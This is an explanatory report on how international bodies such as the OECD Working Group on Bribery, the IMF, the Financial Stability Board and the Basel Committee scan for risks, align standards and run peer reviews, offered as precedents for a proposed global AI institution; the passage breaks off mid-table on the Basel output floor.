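# How international bodies scan for risks, align standards and review each other's regulation: precedents for a global AI body

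## Risk scanning, standard alignment and peer review between states

Most regulation of dangerous industries is national. A parliament passes a law, and a national authority checks whether firms obey it. In some fields, states also run international bodies in which they look for shared risks, align their rules and review each other's regulators. Such bodies exist for banking, money laundering, nuclear power, civil aviation and infectious disease, but few of them can give governments orders.

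Several governments now want a body of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the call, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability. Canada's government has been pressing for a "technology stability board", and its AI minister said in December that the matter was urgent, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). But President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI,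 according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

The Canadian name echoes the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system, and most other proposals also draw on precedents. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and 35 examples that their supporters commonly cite. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies of the most favoured precedents, including the FSB, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Microsoft, itself an AI developer, invited people who had studied or taken part in these organisations to a workshop, and came away thinking that the choice of model matters less than the choice of functions. Functions are a useful starting point because bodies with very different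 histories do much the same few jobs.

### Three functions and how they depend on each other

Horizon scanning is an organised, repeated search for risks that have not yet caused serious harm, so that someone can act early. Standard alignment, also called harmonisation, means making different countries' rules similar enough to require comparable safety, even if the wording differs. In peer review, experts from other members examine one member's rules or practice against an agreed standard. The term does not refer here to the refereeing of scientific papers.

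An invented example shows how horizon scanning works. Three neighbouring countries, North, Middle and South, all make and sell the same camping stove, which burns gas from a pressurised canister. In one summer, North records four small fires, Middle three and South two. Nobody is hurt, and inspectors in each country blame careless campers. Then an official who reads all nine reports notices that every fire started on a very hot day, and that the valve seal softens in heat. No country could have found this pattern from its own few cases.

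North immediately requires its manufacturers to fit a better seal. They complain, fairly, that Middle's stoves are now cheaper. So the three governments agree that every valve must hold at 60 degrees, and each writes this into law. Two years later, inspectors from North and Middle visit South. They find that its law matches the agreement word for word, but the only laboratory that tests valves has had no working oven since spring. South has technical compliance, meaning the required rules exist on paper, but it lacks effectiveness, because the rules do not produce the intended result in practice.

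Without a common standard, the visiting inspectors could have offered South only their opinion, and if they had not visited, North and Middle would have gone on importing South's stoves in good faith. If scanning stops once the standard exists, all three may spend a decade enforcing a rule about valves while hoses cause the fires. A review can also show that the standard is wrong, if the inspectors find that South tests every valve properly and its stoves still catch fire. Somebody then has to start scanning again. Under the FSB's *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (2017), reviewers ask, where possible, whether a standard has had its intended result. They may recommend a new standard but not write it, which is the job of a standard setter, an international body that writes the rules its members should adopt.

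### Why states accept this

The most obvious reason is that harm crosses borders. Nuclear fallout and viruses spread between countries, and a failing bank can bring down foreign lenders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They argue that people can use AI products across borders and that the effects of misuse and accidents spill over, so a government that regulates only at home may fail to control the risks even on its own territory.

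Competition matters at least as much. The best-documented example is corruption, the subject of Jongen's (2021) *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*. In 1977 the United States restricted its companies from bribing foreign officials. Many European countries continued to condone such bribes and even encouraged them through tax benefits, so American firms could lose contracts to less scrupulous rivals. Jongen calls this a prisoner's dilemma. All exporters would be better off if none paid bribes, but a government that cannot see what the others are doing has good reason to be lenient with its own companies. After years of American lobbying, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed an Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. Governments that profit from lax rules have less reason to hurry,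 and the push for this agreement came from the country that had already restricted its own companies twenty years earlier.

States also cooperate because they lack information about each other. A national regulator knows its own firms but learns about foreign ones mainly from the press. When Jongen surveyed people who take part in the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, which reviews how states apply the convention, 84 per cent agreed that without the group it would be hard to find out what other members were doing. This information partly benefits governments that comply, since a government that enforces a costly rule wants to know that others are enforcing it too.

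### Soft law and treaties

Many of these rules are soft law, meaning that states agree on them without making them legally binding. They take effect when each state writes them into its national law.

International banking rules are almost entirely soft law, partly for practical reasons. The negotiators are mostly central bankers and supervisors, the national authorities that check whether banks obey the rules. They can promise to change regulations they control, but they cannot commit their countries to a treaty. They also expect to rewrite the rules after the next crisis, and ratifying an amended treaty can take years.

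Aviation needed binding commitments because an airliner that lands abroad needs a legal right to enter foreign airspace, and the country it enters has to accept the certificates that another government issued for the aircraft and its crew. Accepting another country's approval in place of one's own is called mutual recognition. The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, covers both matters. States adopted a treaty on nuclear safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe.

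Microsoft attributes some of the difference to timing, arguing that states accepted formal commitments more readily as the Second World War ended, whereas they now work through a complicated mix of formal and informal bodies. This is partly right, but timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the nuclear and bribery treaties both date from the 1990s. A treaty also does not always impose detailed duties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety states its duties in general terms, and most of the technical detail is in IAEA standards that do not bind national regulators.

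Soft law, such as informal standards, can still give states something to converge on when treaty talks stall, as *International AI Institutions* points out. Edwards argues in *Can economic surveillance make a difference* that soft law lets the OECD make recommendations without driving countries away, but also notes that few recommendations should be expected to be adopted.

### How a peer review runs

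Outsiders can learn little about how a government applies a rule from the rule itself, whether or not it is binding. The OECD has used peer review to examine what governments do in practice since its founding more than sixty years ago, and other organisations have copied the method. *Peer Review as a Tool for Co-operation and Change* (Pagani, 2002) defines it as the systematic examination of a state's performance by other states, with the ultimate aim of helping that state improve its policies and meet agreed standards. The OECD presents peer review mainly as a way for states to learn from what others have tried, and adds that an outside report can help a government win support at home for difficult measures. Members tolerate being reviewed because all the others are reviewed too. On the OECD's committee for development aid, for instance, members must undergo a review every five to six years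 and also serve as reviewers of the others.

Procedures vary, but the usual order is similar. The government under review first fills in a questionnaire, often including an assessment of its own performance. One of Jongen's interviewees thought this a key moment because it forces departments that rarely talk to sit down together. Meanwhile, the organisation assembles a small team of experts on loan from other members. For a review of one country, the FSB uses three to five experts, who each spend five or six weeks of working time on it. Their home authorities cover the cost. The organisation's permanent staff, called the secretariat, support the team.

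The team then visits the country, which takes about a week in the bribery group's second round of reviews. The secretariat and the team write a draft report, and the reviewed government can correct errors and put its disagreements on record. The members then discuss the draft with the reviewed country in the room, and this step gives peer review its name.

It matters who can block the report at this stage. The FSB decides by consensus, but it defines consensus so that no single member can block what a clear majority supports. The bribery group also denies the reviewed state a veto. Both bodies then publish their reports. An FSB member may ask for highly market-sensitive information to be removed, but political awkwardness is not a valid reason for removal.

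The cycle ends with follow-up, a later check on whether the country has acted on the recommendations it received. At the FSB, the country sends a short progress note after one or two years. The bribery group is stricter. A state that has not dealt adequately with earlier recommendations cannot move on to the next round, and may have to repeat the same evaluation once or even twice.

### What gives a review force

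Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, argues that OECD reviews can move governments towards international standards in two ways, by helping members learn from one another or by letting them apply pressure. In Jongen's survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that the bribery group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and 90 per cent of the national delegates who answered felt under pressure to carry out its recommendations. Embarrassment is the easiest kind of pressure to apply. One delegate said that a country that quarrels with its economic partners at these meetings comes across as "some sort of banana republic". Another described a repeat evaluation as "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us".

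The delegates who feel embarrassed by a critical review often don't make the decisions. They told Jongen that colleagues in other ministries, who never attend the meetings, feel much less bound. Publicity puts pressure on the government as a whole, and the bribery group has issued critical press statements in the reviewed country's language and sent high-level or technical missions to countries including Japan, Brazil and Sweden. But only about half of the respondents thought the group was good at mobilising public pressure. Jongen also cites work by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten on human rights reviews, which found that strategic partners criticise each other less often but take each other's criticism more seriously.

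Financial pressure can move states that shame does not. Investors may treat a bad report as a warning, and several of the delegates Jongen interviewed believed that a poor record harms foreign investment, although their belief is weak evidence that markets react. Loss of access is a more direct penalty. The bribery group once threatened to blacklist British companies because the United Kingdom was not complying with the convention. If a state will not cooperate, others may also be slower to answer its prosecutors' requests for help.

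All of this assumes a government that could comply but would rather not. Some governments lack the staff, money or legal powers to comply, and shaming them achieves little. Under the FSB's handbook, reviewers therefore distinguish, where appropriate, between weaknesses caused by limited capacity or legislative constraints and those caused by unwillingness. The remedy for the first kind is help, such as training, technical advice or model laws. Participants in the bribery group thought this was what the group did worst, and rated its technical assistance clearly below its capacity to promote mutual learning.

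### Four tests

Four questions apply to any of these bodies, whether it deals with banks, reactors, airlines or epidemics: did it identify the danger, did its members' rules converge, did behaviour change, and what is the evidence for each answer?

A body's warning deserves credit if it was early and specific enough to act on and reached someone with the power to act. Counting every warning would be too generous, because a body that warns about everything will always have warned about whatever happened.

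States can adopt similar laws without enforcing them, as the bribery group shows. By the time Jongen wrote, 44 states had signed the convention and passed laws to carry it out, but 21 of them had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Transparency International, a campaign group, counted seven states that actively enforced the convention in 2018 and four in 2020, although six countries had stepped up their efforts in the same period. There are hardly any data on whether companies pay fewer bribes, because bribery is secret.

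A reform that follows a review may owe nothing to it. The government may have planned the change anyway, or several international bodies may have been examining the same law. Jongen therefore makes no claim about causes and reports what participants think. Their views help explain how pressure works but are weak evidence of results, because only 74 of 192 people responded and all of them worked in or for the process they were rating. Comparative studies give better evidence but are rare. Jongen cites one, a survey experiment in Vietnam by Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky, which found less bribery among multinationals subject to the convention than among those from countries outside it. More often, the evidence consists of recommendations that a government reports having carried out, which can show that a country passed a law but not whether the law works.

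## Warning of financial crises: the IMF and the Financial Stability Board

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and monitors the economies of almost every country. Before 2008, no other organisation had as wide a view of these economies, yet the IMF gave few clear warnings of the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in response to that crisis, and what the IMF missed helps explain much of the FSB's work.

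### How the IMF looks for risks

The IMF calls its monitoring surveillance. It monitors individual countries mainly through the Article IV consultation, which is named after an article of the IMF's founding treaty and normally happens every year. A team of IMF economists visits the country, questions officials about their policies and writes a report. The Executive Board, whose members represent the governments that own the IMF, then discusses the report.

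The IMF publishes two global reports twice a year. The *World Economic Outlook* covers growth, inflation and trade, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* covers banks and markets. The Board also meets in strict confidence to discuss the main risks to the outlook.

A series of crises in the 1990s persuaded the IMF that it needed to examine finance more closely. In 1999 it and the World Bank launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which sends a team to examine a country's whole financial system. The team estimates whether the banks could survive a severe recession, compares the country's supervision with international standards and asks how the authorities would handle a failing bank. Participation was voluntary at first, and the United States took no part until after the crash of 2008. The IMF has since made regular assessments compulsory for the countries with the most important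 financial sectors.

The IMF also created a department for capital markets in 2001. In 2006, the year American house prices peaked, it merged that department with another so that the same people would study financial institutions and markets together.

### What the evaluators found

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office works independently of the IMF's managers and at arm's length from its Board. Its report *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, by a team led by Lamdany and Wagner (2011), examined IMF surveillance from 2004 to 2007. The team separately assessed the global reports, the reviews of countries with major financial centres and the reviews of other members. They read internal and published documents, surveyed staff and interviewed officials in member countries and on the Board.

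The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the growing dangers and told its members about them. The IMF fell short of this standard. The evaluators did not blame it for failing to predict the crash or its timing, which would have been a less fair test.

The *Global Financial Stability Report* did describe, at different times, several of the risks that later materialised. But the descriptions were general, gave no idea of scale and appeared alongside an optimistic overall outlook. The *World Economic Outlook* and the IMF's public statements did not mention these risks. A finance minister who read everything the IMF published could reasonably have concluded that nothing was urgent.

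The IMF pressed one warning hard, telling members that large trade and payments imbalances, with the United States borrowing heavily from abroad, could end in a sudden fall of the dollar and a global recession. Lamdany and Wagner thought the IMF was right to treat this as urgent. But the IMF did not connect the imbalances with the risks growing inside the financial system, where the crisis started. In its reviews of the United States and the United Kingdom, it largely endorsed the financial practices behind the boom because it believed they encouraged innovation and growth.

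After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF had also set up a Vulnerability Exercise, an internal check for countries at risk. It left out advanced economies, even though Board members and others called for their inclusion. The only tool the IMF had built specifically to find the next crisis therefore could not have flagged the United States, where that crisis began.

### Why the warnings were weak

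The IMF Independent Evaluation Office sorted the causes of the failure into analytical weaknesses, organisational obstacles, poor internal governance and political constraints. It acknowledged that its view of their relative importance was subjective. It also noted that many of the problems had been known for more than a decade, which makes it harder to attribute the failure to bad luck.

Groupthink was one of the main problems. IMF economists generally believed that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely and that changes in finance were helping to allocate risk well. Most of the economics profession had the same gaps in knowledge, according to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*. It also describes a "silo" mentality, in which staff resisted sharing information or seeking advice outside their own units. Colleagues discouraged dissent, and those who pointed to system-wide risks got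 little attention. The internal review of draft reports failed to connect information from different units or ensure that anyone followed up earlier concerns.

The evidence on political pressure is less clear. Lamdany and Wagner wrote only that political constraints may have had some impact. A staff remark in the evaluation, which Sheng (2011) quoted in a newspaper column, was blunter: "you are owned by these governments". According to a copy of the VoxEU article on the website Berfrois, staff censored themselves even when no government was openly pressuring them. They feared that disagreeing with national officials would hurt their careers, and some were in awe of those officials' expertise.

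IMF staff were much less complacent about smaller advanced countries, according to the same article. This suggests that faulty economics was not the whole explanation, because the IMF could be tougher with less influential governments. However, the smaller countries' problems may simply have been easier to see.

Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem* reports that the IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, accepted the main finding and called it a "humbling fact". His staff were more guarded in their formal reply (IMF 2011). They agreed that speaking truth to power was a valid issue but called it an exceedingly difficult one for any international agency. They said the IMF must, at a minimum, be ready to do it in private.

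There is a good argument for keeping such warnings private. If the IMF announces that a country's banks are weak, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure the IMF warned about. But a private warning puts no public pressure on the government, and outsiders cannot check afterwards whether anyone gave it.

### From the Forum to the Board

The G7 group of rich countries set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 to bring together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. The Forum had few members from emerging economies. In April 2009 the G20, which also includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, replaced it with the FSB, which had a wider membership and a stronger mandate.

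The FSB now brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, as well as the IMF, the World Bank and the main financial standard setters. Six regional groups connect it with about 70 other jurisdictions, according to the notes to an August press release by the FSB (2026). The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, hosts its secretariat in Basel. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also Governor of the Bank of England.

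Members of the FSB decide by consensus in a body called the Plenary. Under its charter, the FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. But members have promised to implement international standards, disclose how far they meet them and undergo regular peer reviews.

The FSB can manage with so little legal power partly because many of the people at its meetings run finance ministries or central banks. They can act on a risk more directly than an IMF economist, who has to persuade such institutions to act. Candour is still a problem, because the officials who look for weaknesses are often responsible for the markets in which they might find them.

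### How the FSB looks for vulnerabilities

The event that sets off a crisis is usually hard to foresee, so the FSB concentrates on vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that could turn a shock into a crisis. For example, a fund that lets investors withdraw their money on any day but holds assets that take months to sell is vulnerable whether the shock is a pandemic, a war or a bank failure.

The method has changed over time. In 2019 Randal Quarles, then the FSB's new chair and an official at the US central bank, announced a review of how it assessed vulnerabilities. He argued that the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis were nearly complete and that it was time to prepare for the next crisis, according to RegReport's *In first address as chairman of global regulators group, Quarles outlines review* (2019). The FSB published a new surveillance framework in 2021.

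The FSB's work begins in a standing committee, where members share data and concerns and identify weaknesses that could affect more than one country. The Plenary discusses the results, and the chair then writes to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, usually just before they meet. The FSB may also study a particular market in more depth. If a problem needs new rules, the FSB can agree recommendations itself or leave the detail to a standard setter, such as the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks.

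Private credit, in which investment funds rather than banks lend to companies, recently went through several of these steps. In April 2026 Bailey named it as one of three areas that needed closer monitoring, along with government bond markets and asset prices, and said a report would follow (Mondo Visione, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). The FSB published the report on 6 May, and Bailey raised the subject again in his letters of August and October. Repeating a warning keeps ministers aware of a risk, but it also suggests that nobody has yet dealt with it.

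Bailey has accepted that the process needs to be faster. In October 2025 he promised surveillance that would be "more flexible and quicker to recognise, and respond to, emerging vulnerabilities" (*BoE’s Bailey vows stronger global action on stablecoin risks*, 2025).

The FSB and the IMF also carry out a joint Early Warning Exercise twice a year. It covers tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage. The IMF contributes mainly the economic analysis and the FSB the view of regulators, and they present the results in confidence to ministers and governors at the IMF's spring and annual meetings.

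This design answers several of the evaluators' complaints by combining economic and financial analysis and covering the advanced economies that the old Vulnerability Exercise left out. The evaluators had recommended a unit that would report directly to the IMF's management on such risks. IMF staff replied in 2011 that the new exercise had in effect met that recommendation, although they were open to sharing its results more widely. Because the presentations are confidential, the public record does not show how often the exercise has given a useful warning.

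### A peer review in detail: crypto-assets in 2025

The FSB carries out country reviews, which examine one member, and thematic reviews, which examine all members on one subject. A country review can be quite narrow. According to Mondo Visione's *Stability Matters* (2025), the reviews of Spain and the Netherlands, scheduled for November 2025, concentrated on how well the financial sector could withstand cyberattacks.

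The thematic review of crypto-assets, published in October 2025, shows how the process works when the rules are new and the market is changing quickly. Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that people can trade without a bank. Stablecoins are crypto-assets whose issuers try to keep their value steady, typically by promising to exchange each one for a dollar and holding reserves to back that promise. If too many holders want their dollars back at once, the issuer may have to sell its reserves quickly, which could disrupt other markets.

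In 2023 the G20 asked the FSB to coordinate a global framework for crypto-asset markets. That July the FSB agreed two sets of recommendations, one for crypto-assets in general and one for stablecoins that could operate worldwide, guided by the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation". The FSB also undertook to check by the end of 2025 what members had done to implement them.

The FSB's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) describes how the FSB carried out the review. Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led twelve other experts from national authorities, the European Central Bank, the IMF and the World Bank, and four people from the FSB's secretariat supported them. They relied mainly on a questionnaire to members. The FSB also invited public feedback, with a deadline of 28 March 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's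 *FSB thematic review on crypto framework* (2025). The team then held one discussion with authorities from the FSB's regional groups and another with outside stakeholders in London. The committee that oversees implementation discussed the draft in September.

The reviewers then placed each jurisdiction at one of five stages, counting the European Union as one jurisdiction.

| Stage in August 2025 | Crypto-assets in general | Global stablecoins |
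|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial regulations | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed but not final | 4 | 4 |
| Framework final | 11 | 5 |

Two years after the FSB agreed the recommendations, 11 of 28 jurisdictions had finished their general rules and only 5 of 29 had finished rules for stablecoins. Meanwhile, the total value of crypto-assets had almost doubled in a year to about $4 trillion, and stablecoins had grown by almost three-quarters to just under $290 billion.

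Five of the 11 jurisdictions with final general rules (The Bahamas, Bermuda, Chile, Nigeria and Thailand) were not FSB members. This shows that members' agreement to a recommendation is a poor predictor of how soon they will act on it. It does not prove that membership makes no difference, because non-members that volunteer for a review are probably keener than average to adopt such rules.

These numbers are an imperfect measure of how well each jurisdiction controls the risks. China and Saudi Arabia count as having no framework, although both prohibit crypto-asset activities and an enforced ban can also reduce risk. A final framework may still have gaps. The European Union's rules deliberately leave out crypto lending and borrowing, an omission the reviewers considered inconsistent with the FSB's recommendations. Many regulators in the jurisdictions they examined did not yet have the tools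 to enforce their rules. Stablecoin rules often lacked adequate capital buffers or plans for an issuer's failure. Secrecy and privacy laws could stop regulators from sharing information across borders.

The reviewers measured progress in writing rules and did not try to judge whether the rules worked, which was sensible because many of them were only months old. The review is therefore evidence of technical compliance but not of effectiveness.

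The United States did not answer the questionnaire, although two American officials were on the review team. At the time, Congress was passing a law on stablecoins, and a presidential working group was publishing its own plans for the industry. The reviewers relied on public documents instead, and included the United States in their count for stablecoins but not in their general count. Some other jurisdictions with substantial crypto markets did not take part either.

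The report ends with eight recommendations. Jurisdictions should check that their plans amount to full implementation, close the gaps and collect better data, while the FSB and the standard setters should promote consistent rules and closer cooperation. None of the recommendations has a deadline; for example, jurisdictions should assess cross-border activity "at the appropriate time".

### Do members carry out what they agree?

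Crypto is a hard case because the rules are recent and the politics changed midway, so the older reforms are a better test. In 2025 South Africa, which then chaired the G20, asked the FSB to review how it monitors the implementation of those reforms. Quarles, a former FSB chair, led the review.

His interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), finds that members have almost completed the reforms to derivatives markets, where opaque contracts between banks had spread losses in 2008. The world's most important banks must now hold funds that can absorb losses if they fail, and supervisors from different countries meet in groups to plan for such a failure. But some members still lack the legal powers to wind down a large bank, or arrangements to pay for it. Members have applied the rules for investment funds unevenly, and the latest bank capital standards are still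 incomplete after nearly two decades.

Quarles also reported a "concerning trend" of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years, despite active monitoring through peer reviews, progress reports and regular discussions. If the FSB already knows which members are behind and they still do not act, better monitoring alone may not help much.

Bailey had already begun to change the FSB's priorities. In a summary of his October 2025 letter to the G20, the FSB (2025) announced that it would shift its focus from writing policy to helping members carry out what they had agreed. The review was also meant to explain the gaps. Its second report, published in October 2026 and listed among the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, examines whether developing policy differently would make it easier to implement. This moves part of the responsibility for the gaps from the members to the FSB, because a rule may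 fit some countries' legal systems badly.

A new thematic review that month, on public backstop funding, pointed to the same problem. This funding is temporary public money that keeps a failing bank running while the authorities restructure it or wind it down. Markets Media's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the reviewers found gaps in how members had put this into practice. The FSB had adopted the underlying standard in 2011.

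### The FSB's warnings about AI in 2026

AI is one of the newest risks on the FSB's list. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, by the blogger elmerdata, traces the FSB's work on AI to November 2024, when the board published an assessment of how the technology could threaten financial stability. The dangers included cyberattacks, dependence on a few technology suppliers, and markets in which many firms' systems react in the same way. In a second report in October 2025, the FSB set out what supervisors could measure, such as how many firms relied on the same models and how easily they could replace them, and acknowledged that monitoring was still at an early stage.

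On 10 June 2026 the FSB published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for comment, with 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. The FSB strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult the practices, but said that they were not an international standard and that it had not designed them for the risks of frontier models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Some of the practices could still help firms respond to those risks.

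Such documents can have practical effects without legal force, because a bank has reason to read a list of good practices that its supervisor helped to write. Another law firm, Skadden, expected the practices to influence supervisors and advised banks to compare their own arrangements with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

At the end of August, Bailey sent a two-page letter about frontier models to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* noted that this was a change of emphasis from his two previous letters.

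Bailey's most immediate concern was cyber risk. Frontier models could make attacks faster, larger and cheaper, and a successful attack on shared infrastructure could damage confidence in the whole financial system. He also saw a danger in the markets. Investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares at high prices, many in AI companies. AI companies and large cloud providers had also invested in each other, so losses at one could spread quickly to the rest.

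He advised financial firms to fix software weaknesses faster, prepare for the failure of important technology suppliers and be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). He asked governments to take appropriate steps, as a priority, to support the safe release and deployment of models. He wrote that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to a Reuters story by Seers.

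Bailey's letter went to finance ministers and central bankers, who can tell banks to prepare for cyberattacks but do not usually decide whether a company may release an AI model. He was asking ministers to raise that question with colleagues at home. The FSB had no power to require anything of the letter's recipients or of AI developers, and said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise.

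At the request of the United States, which chaired the G20 that year, the FSB delivered the final version of the 12 practices in October, ahead of a G20 meeting in Bangkok. It said that safe adoption of AI would remain on its agenda in 2027. A few weeks before the delivery, Trump had told the UN that his country rejected global control of AI. Non-binding advice to banks about their own use of AI is evidently easier to accept than an international institution with some authority over the models.

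### Do warnings lead to action?

Critics of these bodies can accept that the warnings are often sound but doubt that they change much. The FSB's record on investment funds supports that doubt. In 2017 it published recommendations on funds that offer quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed for cash, and public authorities had to step in to support the markets. Five years later, some members had still not acted, and Quarles found gaps in the rules for these funds and for money market funds, which many investors treat almost like bank accounts.

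Quarles wrote that identifying vulnerabilities and agreeing recommendations is not enough if nobody implements the recommendations. But he defended the FSB's approach. Members remain free to decide when and how to carry out a recommendation, and in return the FSB gets recommendations that ministries, central banks and supervisors from very different countries all support. A body with binding powers might get its members to agree to much less. The derivatives reforms show that the voluntary method can work, at least when a crisis is recent and the G20's leaders are paying attention. The crypto review shows that it can be much slower without that pressure.

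Another reply is that successful warnings are hard to see. If supervisors make banks safer in time, the crisis does not happen and nobody can prove that it would have. Quarles suggested counting how often governments and central banks have to rescue markets with extraordinary measures, which should be rare if the system is working. Such rescues were needed in 2020 and again during the banking turmoil of 2023. That record is unimpressive, although no financial regulator could have prevented the pandemic that led to the 2020 rescues.

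It is almost impossible for outsiders to test the defence that officials give their frankest warnings in private, though it may be true. The IMF's failure is known in such detail because its evaluators had access to internal documents and staff, and did not report to the managers whose work they judged. The FSB has no permanent evaluation office of this kind. A former chair is leading its current review, with help from four members of its own Plenary.

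## Aligning bank capital rules: the Basel Committee

The FSB oversees financial reform as a whole but leaves the detailed rules for banks to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which is 35 years older. The Committee's members are 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards are soft law, but members agree in its charter to apply them in full to their internationally active banks. The best known standards set how much capital a bank must have.

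### The temptation to require too little

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, mostly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. The bank lends it out along with its depositors' money rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Capital is useful because the owners bear losses first.

Suppose a bank lends 100, of which 8 is its owners' capital and 92 comes from depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the owners lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the bank had only 4 of capital, the same loss would use up all of it and leave the bank unable to repay its depositors in full.

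Owners may still prefer to put in less. If the loans earn a profit of 1 a year, owners get a return of 12.5 per cent on capital of 8 but 25 per cent on capital of 4. A bank with little capital can also accept a smaller profit on each loan and take customers from its rivals. Governments therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as with bribery, because lenient rules help a country's banks win business abroad, while foreign lenders and depositors bear part of the losses if those banks fail.

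### From Herstatt to a common minimum

In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a small West German bank with a large role in currency trading, collapsed, and banks that had unfinished trades with it faced heavy losses. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, set up the Committee at the end of that year. Its first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, was narrower than its later capital rules. It divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between supervisors in the home and host countries, so that no branch would escape supervision.

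Capital became the main subject in the early 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis was beginning, and members worried that the largest international banks had less and less capital to set against growing risks. They also wanted to remove the competitive advantage that banks gained from lenient rules at home, according to the Basel Committee's own history. In July 1988 they agreed that by the end of 1992 banks should have a capital ratio of at least 8 per cent, using this formula:

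**capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets**

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage that reflects its risk. Under the 1988 accord, a loan to a company counted in full, a typical home loan counted at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country did not count. A bank with 100 of each kind of loan therefore had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed capital of 12.

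By September 1993 the Committee had confirmed that the Group of Ten's main international banks met the minimum. Almost every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the accord, though it had no legal force and many of those countries had no seat on the Committee. The simplicity of the 8 per cent minimum probably made it easier to copy.

### Letting banks measure their own risks

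The weights were crude. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a struggling one. Since the struggling company paid more interest, the accord gave banks a reason to choose the riskier borrower.

The Committee's remedy was to let banks measure more of their own risk. In 1996 it allowed them to use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Basel II, a new accord in June 2004, extended the idea to ordinary lending. A bank could now estimate how likely its borrowers were to default, if its supervisor approved its models. Other banks used the standardised approach, in which the Committee sets the weights. Under Basel II, supervisors also had to review each bank's capital themselves, and banks had to publish more about their risks. The Bundesbank describes these requirements as the second and third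 "pillars" of the accord.

A good model can measure risk better than a short list of fixed weights. But a bank needs less capital when its model shows less risk, so it has a reason to prefer the model that gives the lowest estimate.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2014) reports that the 2007–09 crisis showed many banks in the United States and elsewhere did not have enough good-quality capital to absorb large losses. At the height of the crisis, many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks published. The Committee tightened some rules in 2009 and agreed a much larger package, Basel III, in December 2010. Basel III required more of a bank's capital to be common equity, the money that ordinary shareholders stand to lose. It also added a buffer of 2.5 per cent to the 8 per cent minimum, bringing the total to 10.5 per cent in normal times, before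 any additions for the largest banks. A bank that dips into this buffer must limit its dividends and other payouts.

Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with all of its assets, without weighting them by risk. New liquidity rules require banks to hold enough cash, or assets they can quickly turn into cash, to survive 30 days of stress.

None of this showed whether the banks' models were reliable. Two banks can report different risk weights because they lend to different borrowers, so in 2013 the Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, banks and companies. Since the borrowers were identical, any differences in risk weights had to come from the banks' methods or from what their supervisors allowed. For a bank with a true capital ratio of 10 per cent, the choice of method could raise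 or lower the published figure by as much as two percentage points, though most of the banks were within one point.

An error of two percentage points is large when the whole requirement is about 10 per cent. An investor comparing a bank at 9 per cent with one at 11 per cent could not be sure which was safer. A weakness of the test is that borrowers of this kind rarely default, so banks had few past losses on which to base their estimates. Their models may agree more closely on home loans, for which they have far more data.

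### The output floor

The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017. It kept the models but limited how much capital a bank could save by using them. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure the standardised approach would give.

Take a bank with standardised risk-weighted assets of 100, whose own model gives only 60. At 10.5 per cent, it would need this much capital:

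| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
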